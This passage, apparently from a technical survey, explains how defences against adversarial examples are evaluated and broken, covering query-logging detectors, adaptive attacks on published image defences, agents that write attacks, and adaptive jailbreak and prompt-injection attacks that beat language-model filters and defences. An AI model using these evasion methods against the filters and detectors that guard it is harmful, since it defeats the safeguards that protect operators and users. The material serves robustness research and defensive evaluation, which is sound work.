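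The earlier attack success rates of 0% made the detectors look better than they were, because the evaluators ended each attack at its first rejected query. Blacklight rejects queries without banning anyone, so a real attacker could have continued. Detection can also come too late. On the malware task, an unmodified label-only attack called SurFree succeeded 91% of the time, after an average of 210 queries.

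Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) responded with a better measure of similarity in *AdvQDet*. They fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a large model that matches pictures to text, so that an image and its perturbed versions get nearly the same code, even if the perturbation is designed to separate them. They report that AdvQDet detects seven attacks more than 99% of the time within five queries and resists three kinds of adaptive attack, including the kind Feng and colleagues used.

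AdvQDet can respond to a suspicious query by repeating its answer to the earlier, similar one, rather than rejecting the query. The attacker then learns nothing new, and a false alarm does less harm because an innocent user usually still gets the right label. The label will be wrong if the two pictures look alike but belong to different classes.

Like Blacklight's good results before 2023, these come from the designers' own tests. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier detectors could catch most attacks only by flagging many innocent users, so a detection rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic.

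Lee, Fang and Chang (June 2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, address false alarms. Their detector groups similar queries, using fingerprints with a secret random component, then checks how the model's confidence changes over the course of each group. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift. They expect it to vary without a pattern in a series of camera stills. The detector applies a standard statistical test for such patterns to groups of at least 15 queries.

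They compared it with Blacklight on four kinds of query sequence, using 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many each system flagged. They had tuned the second version of Blacklight for the highest overall accuracy.

| Detector | Data | Attacks | Unrelated images | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
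| Blacklight, tuned | CIFAR-10 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned | ImageNet | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | ImageNet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight flags almost any camera feed as an attack, and tuning it to ignore camera feeds makes it miss about half the real attacks. The new detector avoids both problems in this test. In a harder test, where Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries into thousands of innocent ones, 6% of the ImageNet queries flagged by the new detector were innocent, compared with 42% of those flagged by Blacklight.

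Those percentages depend on how common attacks are among the sequences. Seeing no false alarms in 300 innocent sequences is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If one sequence in a thousand on a real service is an attack, that rate would produce about ten false alarms for every attack caught.

The evidence that this detector withstands adapted attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 20 images from each dataset, with up to 50,000 queries per image, and neither attack succeeded. But on CIFAR-10 their attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had success rates of 82% and 98%. The networks and settings differ, but if an attack fails against a detector known to be weak, its failure against a new detector is not evidence that the new one is robust.

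On ImageNet, the adapted attacks succeeded against Blacklight in 35% and 55% of cases, so their failure against the new detector is some evidence in its favour. With only 20 images, though, the true success rate of either attack could be as high as about 14%. Lee and colleagues ran this test only on the first stage, which looks for similarity. They did not test an attack designed to get past the confidence check.

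Their CIFAR-10 result suggests that before trying an adapted attack on a new query-logging detector, testers should first run it on the undefended network and on an older detector that such attacks are known to beat. The report should then give the number of queries before detection, the attack's success rate if it continues after a rejection, and the false-alarm rate on traffic with many near-duplicates.

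### Attacks that need only one query

Random answers, false scores and query logs all interfere with a search that runs through the defended service. A transfer attack avoids this interference because the attacker searches on another model and sends the service only the finished image. The query log then contains no similar images to compare it with. A defence that distorts scores returns the same wrong label as the undefended network would. A randomised defence may return the right label on some queries, but the attacker can allow for this by moving the image a little further past the boundary.

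Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their system can't detect transfer attacks. They suggest pairing it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made on several other models. The combination is reasonable for a service whose weights are secret. They describe transfer attacks as surprisingly effective but not certain to succeed, so an attacker can't know in advance whether a given image will fool the service.

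Leaked weights remove that uncertainty. The attacker can run HopSkipJump or PGD on a private copy for as long as necessary and submit each finished image once. If the code has leaked too, the attacker can average over a randomised defence's noise and delete the step that distorts the scores. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept that logging queries isn't feasible in this situation, because the operator never sees the attacker's search.

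If the underlying network leaks, the defended system is only about as robust as that network, which has close to 0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets if it was trained ordinarily. An evaluator can measure this by attacking the bare network without a query limit and submitting each resulting adversarial example to the full system. This figure belongs next to the number of queries an outsider would need, because an operator can't tell from the query count alone how much of the protection would survive a leak.

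## Fitting the attack to the defence, by hand and by machine

PGD and HopSkipJump don't account for how a defence works, and both can fail on a model that isn't robust, even if the evaluator has its code and weights and can run them for as long as they like. An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. Sometimes it uses the same search and changes only the goal.

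### A detector that catches both standard attacks

Roth and colleagues (2019) proposed The Odds are Odd, a detector that rejects an image if its logits change too much under random noise. It adds noise to the image many times and measures how far, on average, the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit falls.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why standard attacks trigger the detector. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it ends with an unusually confident wrong answer, and noise removes much of that confidence. An attack that minimises the change to the image ends just past the boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back to its true class. Suppose noise reduces the gap from 10 to 9 for a clean image, from 30 to 18 for a PGD image, and from 0.1 to −6 for an image just past the boundary. The gap falls by 1, 12 and 6.1 respectively, so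 a detector with a threshold of 3 accepts the clean image and rejects both attacked images.

An evaluator who ran one attack from each family would conclude that the detector works. However, an attack can also aim for a wrong answer with ordinary confidence. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits $z$ match it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

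Roth and colleagues had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Averaging over the noise during the search reduced the detection rate to 0%. Roth and colleagues had also tried averaging, but with the ordinary loss, which still produced images that the classifier labelled with too much confidence.

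Another detector in the study, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, makes two checks. It rejects an image if noise changes the output too much, which catches images near the boundary. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change its label, which catches images far from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD to get a confident adversarial example, then used binary search along the line back to the original image to find a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with no attacked image detected.

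### Thirteen published defences

The study covers 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a clear idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They made their selection before they knew the results and report every case, so they left none out for holding up. But the sample isn't random, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all published defences would fail.

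Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They also report that at least two of the 13 defences had no such test. The tests were often weak because defenders reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence.

The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that eight of the defences classify correctly. The $L_\infty$ budget is $8/255$ or 0.031 unless the table gives another.

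| Defence | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0 | 0.16 | averages over noisy copies |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24 | below 0.5 | aims at each class's target point |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | below 5 | removes numerically unstable steps |
| Ensemble diversity, ε = 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | takes more steps, then walks the boundary |
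| EMPIR | 13.5 (ε = 0.1) | 1.5 | averages three models' probabilities |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 | follows the gradient through the mixing |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50 | 32 | averages over the random masks |
| Asymmetrical training, integrated version | 30 | 11 | targets one class at a time |
| Asymmetrical training, generative version | 55 | 37 | targets one class at a time |

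The two detectors above bring the total to ten. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against a generative classifier, which scores each class partly by how well it can reconstruct the image. To beat a defence that compresses images with a Fourier-type transform, an attacker had to change a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The last defence, which detects attacks on speech recognition, raised the median change an attacker needed from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale.

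All 13 defences did worse than their designers had claimed, but some kept part of their robustness. Mixup inference, which mixes each input with other images and averages the predictions, fell to 43.9% accuracy under attack. Its adversarially trained base network scored 42.5%, so mixing added almost no robustness. The generative version of asymmetrical training kept 37% accuracy, and further attack steps and restarts lowered this by only about one more point.

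Tramèr and colleagues draw several lessons from these cases, which amount to a working method:

1. Start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. Add complications only if it fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.
2. Attack the whole defence, including any step that processes the image first. The Fourier-type defence looked hard to differentiate, but every step already had a usable gradient.
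3. Find the part that matters. The generative classifier adds four terms to get each class's score, but only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone cut accuracy below 5%.
4. Choose a goal that is easy to optimise, such as one particular wrong class or the features of a clean image.
5. Check that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success.
6. Try different kinds of search, including searches that need only scores or labels.
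7. If the defence includes adversarial training, train it on a strong adaptive attack. ME-Net's 32% is worse than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same type of network.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Asymmetrical training gives each class its own detector, and its designers attacked the generative version by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 1. Raising both scores by 2 increases this attack's loss from 1 to 3 but doesn't change the label. An attack that maximised the wrong class's score minus the true class's would not waste its perturbation budget this way, because that difference stays at −3.

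### Did two of them need a boundary attack?

Fidel and colleagues count two black-box boundary attacks among the 13 cases, but the study itself doesn't support that number.

Only the attack on ensemble diversity includes a full boundary search. PGD had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. Tripling its step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original. One run lowered accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats lowered it to 0%. This attack uses the model's gradients to follow the boundary, so it isn't black-box, and they list it separately from score-based and decision-based attacks.

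Ordinary gradient attacks also did poorly on k-winners-take-all, but the attack that broke it still searched the loss surface. The attack on Turning a Weakness into a Strength comes closest to using only the defended model's answers, since its binary search needs just the outcomes of the defence's two checks, but that search starts from an image that PGD produced.

None of the 13 final attacks was entirely a label-only boundary attack, so the case for running one on every new defence needs other evidence. One example is defensive distillation, which stopped gradient attacks but not the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and colleagues do support the practice. Their biggest concern about the original tests of k-winners-take-all was that Xiao and colleagues had left out attacks using only scores or labels.

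### Searching for the attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also point out that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and that it can't be applied directly to detectors.

The argument is convincing for a fixed package such as AutoAttack but weaker for a program that examines the defence and adapts its attack to it. Someone could design a defence to defeat such a program, but they could do the same against a particular human expert. Experiments are needed to show how much a program can find.

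Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program, called Adaptive AutoAttack or A³. It combines parts that experts had used before, including eight basic attacks, a range of losses, and changes that make the network easier to attack. The search runs as follows:

1. Make a copy of the defence. Try removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, and try a substitute gradient wherever one might help. Test each version with APGD and keep the one that produces the most successful attacks on the original defence.
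2. Try many combinations of attack, loss and settings on a small sample of images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest which combination to try next.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack broke, and search for another attack on the rest.

A³ found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences, and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14. The first step should also help with the removable denoisers that Boytsov and colleagues used to fool AutoAttack, because a denoiser returns an image the same size as its input.

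A³ can only combine parts that are already in its library. Yao and colleagues say that it automates some of the process and that experts still have to invent new attacks. They describe their search space as including decision-based attacks, but none of the eight attacks they list for the evaluation works from labels alone. An evaluator who uses A³ still has to add one that does, such as HopSkipJump.

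A more recent tool, *Auto-ART* (2026), automates some of the checks that should come before an attack. One check compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, it would flag k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack left accuracy about 20 points lower than APGD with cross-entropy did. Boytsov's random ensemble with denoisers would be borderline, with a gap of 15 points between PGD and Square Attack, because it obstructs both attacks. The main attacks in *Auto-ART* all use gradients, so a warning should lead to tests with other attacks.

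### Agents that read the defence's code

A language model that can write and run programs isn't limited to a fixed library. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether such agents could break image defences on their own. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 different defences with public code. They couldn't get most of that code to run within a few hours, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 clean, simplified implementations from a self-study course.

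An agent gets the paper, the code, a working version of the defence and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a stated $L_\infty$ budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images. The table combines the original results with those in the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. All the named models are from Anthropic.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
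|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The original paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's real-world score as 6 of 51 in the text but 9 of 51 in a figure caption. Either way, the agents did much better on tidy code. None of the original agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

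Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 31 of the 51 real-world defences into a usable form, got gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 13 with FGSM and 11 with PGD. Agents often got stuck trying to obtain a useful gradient, which a label-only attack doesn't need. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free searches can break many defences, but they wanted to know whether a model could write a white-box attack. Someone auditing a defence should also let the agent use a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump.

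The highest score an agent can reach is also unknown, and it is below 100% if some of the 51 defences really are robust. Mądry's network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so by this rule even AutoAttack doesn't break it.

The newest model in Nicholas Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public table of attack logs, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there don't appear to be published scores for 2026 models. Agents have since become much better at writing code, so the best current ones would probably score above 37%.

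*Claudini* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a related task. Its agents repeatedly modified and tested white-box attacks on language models. The attacks they found outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison, and also worked on other models and tasks. Even tuning the settings of existing attacks helped considerably. *Claudini* presents this work as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing. Given these results and those of A³, the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated seems too strong, though neither shows that an evaluator can do without an expert.

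### What happened with language-model defences

Defences for language models usually address one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computation. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack: a gradient-based method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes, and a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

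| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions in the prompt | 3 | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A check that relies on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other measured differently |

The rates can't be compared across rows because the tests differed. On one of the secret checks, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. This is a rare direct measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence, but it covers only one case.

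There is less evidence on how the four kinds of attack compare, because Nasr and colleagues didn't run every method on every defence. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best. On one prompt-based defence, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%, but they still call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three. On a selected subset of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The 100% is the participants' collective result, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

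### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Much of what evaluators learned from image classifiers carries over to text. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail when an attacker changes them, and training on that list doesn't help much against new ones. An attacker can also fool both a filter and the model behind it, as with the image detectors. The same three levels of access apply, with generated text in place of the predicted label.

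With images, an expert works out what to attack and writes the code, and a program then finds the perturbation far better than a person could. With text, people are also very good at writing the attack itself. Gradients are less useful for text because the input consists of separate words or word fragments, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Testing a language-model defence therefore requires both human attackers and automated searches.

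Success is also harder to measure. Anyone can check whether an image classifier returned the wrong label, but deciding whether a text breaks a safety rule takes judgement. The automatic graders often used for this can be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

The biggest difference is that text has no agreed norm. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can write anything, without having to resemble an original, so there is no accepted perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A language model may still have something like a boundary between refusing and complying, but there is no standard distance $d(x)$ to that boundary to measure or certify from below.

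Evaluators often count attempts instead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against this Anthropic model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. So some cases must be much harder than others, and an evaluator can't calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one.

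Newer models do better on this kind of measure. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attackers' success rates within 15 attempts as 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a limit on attempts restricts the attacker much less clearly than a limit on distance does. An image budget of $8/255$ covers the same set of images however the attacker searches, whereas the strength of 15 attempts depends heavily on whether the attacker copied them from an old list or chose them after weeks of practice on a similar model.

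## Combining the results: a worked audit of a defence built for both attacks

After running both families of attack, an evaluator has one accuracy per attack and needs a single figure for the defence. An attacker with full access can try every attack on an image and keep whichever works, so the evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

### Counting survivors image by image

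Joint robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both without an attack and under every attack tested. Suppose a model classifies all ten test images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 5, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8. Robust accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the average is also 50%. The model withstands both attacks only on images 9 and 10, so its joint robust accuracy is 20%.

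The two separate results can't reveal this. If both attacks had broken the same five images, the joint figure would be 50%, and if they had broken different ones it would be 0%. In general, for attacks that leave accuracies $A_1,\dots,A_m$, the joint robust accuracy $J$ satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{k}(1-A_k)\Big)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min_k A_k .$$

The gap between the lowest single-attack result and the joint result depends on how much the sets of images broken by each attack overlap. In the AutoAttack results above, the gap was 0.2 points for Mądry's network, where the attacks broke nearly the same images, and 2.2 points for Wang and Zhang's.

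To combine PGD's results at a fixed budget with HopSkipJump's distances, the evaluator can record for each image $x_i$ the distance $D_i$ of the closest adversarial example that any attack found. An image that the model gets wrong without an attack has $D_i=0$, and an image that no attack broke has $D_i=\infty$. Then

$$J(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images with } D_i>\varepsilon .$$

This curve can't rise as the budget grows, because an example found within a small budget also counts at every larger one.

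The results of targeted attacks have to be combined for each image. When the evaluator targets each of nine wrong classes in turn, the image counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. Counting attempts instead of images makes the model look more robust than it is.

Randomised defences can cause the opposite error. If a defence misclassifies an image on 5% of queries by chance, and each of 20 attacks gets one try, at least one will appear to succeed 64% of the time. Resubmitting each finished image many times, as in the tests of randomised defences above, guards against this.

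An average over classes can mislead too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They trained the classifiers themselves, and none is used in real voting machines. At an $L_\infty$ budget of $16/255$, one small network had a robust accuracy of 50%, because the attack flipped every blank bubble and none of the filled ones. Their assumed attacker is a ballot printer, who can only make blank bubbles count as filled, so the network's robust accuracy against that attacker was 0%.

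### Signs that an attack has failed

Joint robust accuracy is only as good as the attacks behind it. Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack is missing adversarial examples:

1. Accuracy stays flat or rises as the budget grows.
2. Some images survive an unlimited budget. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so a model can't keep more than 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equal classes.
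3. A label-only, score-based or transfer attack beats the white-box attacks.
4. The attack leaves many images unbroken on the undefended model.
5. One large gradient step works better than many small ones.
6. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

Athalye and colleagues list all of these except the fourth as typical of masked gradients, and warn that their list may not cover every case. The fourth is the control recommended above for label-only attacks, and it can expose a weak attack of either family.

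The ballot classifiers show several of these signs, although nobody had tried to defend them. The table gives the accuracy of two copies of the same network, ResNet-20, on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. Mahmood and colleagues trained one copy on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other on those plus artificial marks close to the border between blank and filled.

| Training set | Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
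|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| With borderline marks | APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With borderline marks | APGD, logit gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear marks only | PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks only | FGSM, cross-entropy | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Clear marks only | APGD, logit gap | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |

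A budget of $255/255$ lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so the true robust accuracy at that budget is zero. PGD still left the first network with 16.6% accuracy, the same as at every smaller budget. APGD became a less effective attack as its budget grew. On the second network, a single FGSM step found adversarial examples at large budgets where PGD and APGD with cross-entropy found none.

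The cause was the rounding described in the first section. For one image, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero. Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the two logits, which is the numerator of the DLR loss (the full loss needs a third class). This change alone reduced the first network's accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget they tried.

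A warning sign doesn't show what the correct figure is. The second network's results under PGD were clearly wrong, but even the better attack broke none of its images at $4/255$. The network's gradients were masked, and it may also have been robust to small changes.

### The two penalties

Fidel and colleagues designed their defence to resist both families of attack and tested it with both, so it makes a good case for an audit. They start from an ordinary trained network and continue training it with the loss

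$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{sens}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{Jac}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy. The sensitivity penalty $L_{\text{sens}}$ is meant to hide adversarial examples by flattening the loss surface, and the Jacobian penalty $L_{\text{Jac}}$ to push the decision boundary away.

For each batch, training computes the sensitivity penalty as follows:

1. Draw $N$ random points at an $L_2$ distance of exactly $r$ from each image.
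2. Run the images and the random points through the network, and record the logits and the outputs of the hidden layers.
3. For each neuron $j$ in layer $i$, compute the average absolute change in its output, $\Delta_{ij}$.
4. Divide that by $r$, by the number of neurons $n_i$ in the layer, and by the neuron's average output. Fidel and colleagues call the result the neuron's sensitivity.
5. Multiply each sensitivity by the neuron's average output, to give active neurons more weight, and add everything up.

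Step 5 multiplies by the same number that step 4 divided by, so the two cancel and the penalty is simply

$$L_{\text{sens}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{r\,n_i}\sum_j\Delta_{ij}.$$

The penalty therefore measures absolute changes, so a network can lower it by shrinking its layers' outputs. For example, a hidden layer might use ReLU, the usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Halving that layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights halves the first layer's share of the penalty. The network still computes the same function, so the boundary hasn't moved and no attack has become harder.

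Random points also reveal little about the worst case. For a linear score on an image with $d$ colour values, a random step changes the score on average by about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ times as much as the worst step of the same length, or 1.4% as much for a CIFAR-10 image. Training can make the average change very small but leave a few directions in which the score changes quickly, and an attacker needs only one.

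Fidel and colleagues expect successful training to make the logits nearly constant within distance $r$ of each image. If that held in every direction, the label couldn't change within that distance, and the sensitivity penalty alone would have made the model robust. The experiments must test whether the penalty achieved this or only removed the gradient that attacks follow.

### How they tested it

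The CIFAR-10 model is a VGG19, a standard image network, with 92.43% clean accuracy. Fidel and colleagues retrained it for 100 epochs with $r=3$, once with each penalty alone and once with both. They say they used $N=5$ random points per image throughout, but their list of settings gives 10 for CIFAR-10. Each point adds a forward pass to training. They aimed for the largest $\lambda$ that did not harm accuracy. In the combined model, the weight on the Jacobian penalty is 0.01, a tenth of its value in the Jacobian-only model.

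The evaluation assumed an attacker with full access and measured all distances in $L_2$. It used 1,024 test images for untargeted attacks and 113 for targeted attacks, which aimed each image at all nine wrong classes for a total of 1,017 attempts. The results table appears to group HopSkipJump with the targeted attacks. The evaluation also included PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples made on the undefended network.

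Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy in per cent at budgets of 3 and 10.

| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | Jacobian only | Sensitivity only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.43 | 87.60 | 88.96 | 89.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 2 / 0 | 68 / 4 | 90 / 90 | 74 / 70 |
| HopSkipJump | 52 / 44 | 85 / 58 | 43 / 29 | 77 / 68 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 4 / 4 | 40 / 10 | 69 / 69 | 64 / 63 |
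| PGD, untargeted | 29 / 20 | 41 / 7 | 83 / 79 | 73 / 67 |
| PGD, untargeted, transferred | – | 80 / 60 | 32 / 21 | 53 / 22 |
| PGD, targeted, transferred | – | 87 / 82 | 38 / 6 | 76 / 64 |

Fidel and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity penalty stops gradient attacks, the Jacobian penalty stops boundary attacks, and the combined model keeps both benefits. The second and third rows seem to support this. The sensitivity model does well against Carlini-Wagner and badly against HopSkipJump, while the combined model does well against both.

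### The boundary attack failed its control

The results for the undefended network undermine this conclusion. At a budget of 10, HopSkipJump left that network with 44% accuracy, while targeted Carlini-Wagner left it with 0%. So adversarial examples existed for practically every attempt, and HopSkipJump missed nearly half of them. The combined model's 68% accuracy under HopSkipJump could therefore reflect the same weakness in the attack.

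The Jacobian-only model shows how far off the measurement can be. At a budget of 10, its accuracy was 58% under HopSkipJump, which Fidel and colleagues read as strong resistance to boundary attacks, but 4% under targeted Carlini-Wagner. The Jacobian penalty may have moved the boundary, but the boundary was still within a distance of 10 for nearly all of these images.

The attack probably had enough queries. Its settings specify 50 rounds, with an initial batch of 100 probes. If the batch grew as in the original HopSkipJump, each attempt used about 24,000 probes.

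The starting points are a more likely cause. Fidel and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as starting from an image in the target class, but they don't explain how they chose that image. One of their settings, an initial size of 1,000, probably limits how many random images the software tries. Networks often assign most random noise to one or two classes, so for many targets the software may not have found a starting image, and the attack may never have begun.

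The undefended results fit that explanation. Accuracy fell only from 52% to 44% between budgets of 3 and 10, and on MNIST only from 71% to 69% between 1 and 5. If the searches had started and then stopped too early, many would have ended at intermediate distances, and accuracy would have fallen more between the two budgets. Starting each search from a real photograph of the target class would test the explanation with almost no extra work.

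Untargeted PGD failed the same control. At a budget of 10, it left the undefended network with 20% accuracy, while targeted PGD left it with 0%. A saturated cross-entropy loss would produce this pattern, as it can with defensive distillation. The step size may also have contributed. The settings suggest 1,000 steps of length 0.01, so PGD could reach a distance of 10 only if every step went in the same direction.

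### The gradient attacks failed too

On the sensitivity-only model, targeted Carlini-Wagner left 90% accuracy at both budgets, slightly above the model's clean accuracy on the full test set, so the attack appears to have found almost no adversarial examples. Despite its faults, HopSkipJump reduced the same model's accuracy to 43% and 29%. At a budget of 10, targeted PGD examples transferred from the undefended network left 6% accuracy, while direct PGD left 81%. The unchanged accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and the success of attacks that never used the model's gradient both suggest gradient masking.

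HopSkipJump did better on this model than on the undefended one, so the sensitivity penalty may even have brought the boundary closer to some images. The attack could also have done better because starting points were easier to find, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The combined model has the same problem in a milder form. Untargeted Carlini-Wagner left 64% of images correctly classified at a budget of 3 and 63% at 10, so more than tripling the budget fooled the model on almost no further images. Direct PGD left 73% and 67%, but PGD examples made on the undefended network left only 53% and 22%. At the larger budget, at least 45% of the test images therefore had an adversarial example that direct PGD missed. Fidel and colleagues nevertheless write that transfer attacks don't work against any of their models.

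**The combined model's joint robust accuracy is therefore at most 53% at a budget of 3 and 22% at a budget of 10.** Its true robust accuracy may be much lower. The model misclassifies about 11% of the images without an attack. If Carlini-Wagner and the transferred PGD examples each fooled it on different images from the rest, it would classify only about 28% of all images correctly under both attacks at a budget of 3, and none at 10.

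Fidel and colleagues fixed the random seed so that every attack would get the same images. With a record of which images each attack succeeded on, we could compute the exact joint figure, but we can only compute a range from the published averages.

The targeted rows are even harder to combine. The combined model's 74% under targeted Carlini-Wagner means about 264 of the 1,017 attempts ended in a wrong label. Those failures could include at least one for each of the 113 images, or they could all fall on 30 images. The share of images that survived all nine attempts could therefore be anything from 0% to 74%.

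Fidel and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the combined model, and neither lowered accuracy much. One restarted Carlini-Wagner up to 400 times from random points. The other averaged the gradient over ten random points within a radius of 0.01, 300 times smaller than the distance over which the sensitivity penalty is meant to flatten the network. If the gradient is nearly flat across that region, averaging it over ten points won't help. Both attacks still depend on the search that the masking had stopped.

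The defence adds no filter or random step at inference for an attacker to get round, and the paper argues that this makes it inherently hard to attack adaptively. But training can produce weights that mask gradients, as single-step adversarial training sometimes does.

A better adaptive attack might start from the transferred images that fool the combined model. These are already on the wrong side of its boundary, so a boundary attack such as HopSkipJump can move from them towards the original image. For 31% of the images, the transferred examples succeeded at a budget of 10 but not at 3. A boundary attack could bring some of these examples within 3, and if it did so for all of them, the 53% would fall to 22%.

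### The MNIST results are more encouraging

On MNIST, Fidel and colleagues used a small convolutional network, $r=1$, and budgets of 1 and 5.

| MNIST | Undefended | Jacobian only | Sensitivity only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 | 94.95 | 95.65 | 96.22 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted, 10,000 steps | 2 / 1 | 26 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 73 / 10 |
| PGD, untargeted | 58 / 29 | 55 / 3 | 35 / 9 | 84 / 31 |
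| PGD, untargeted, transferred | – | 93 / 86 | 81 / 44 | 95 / 84 |
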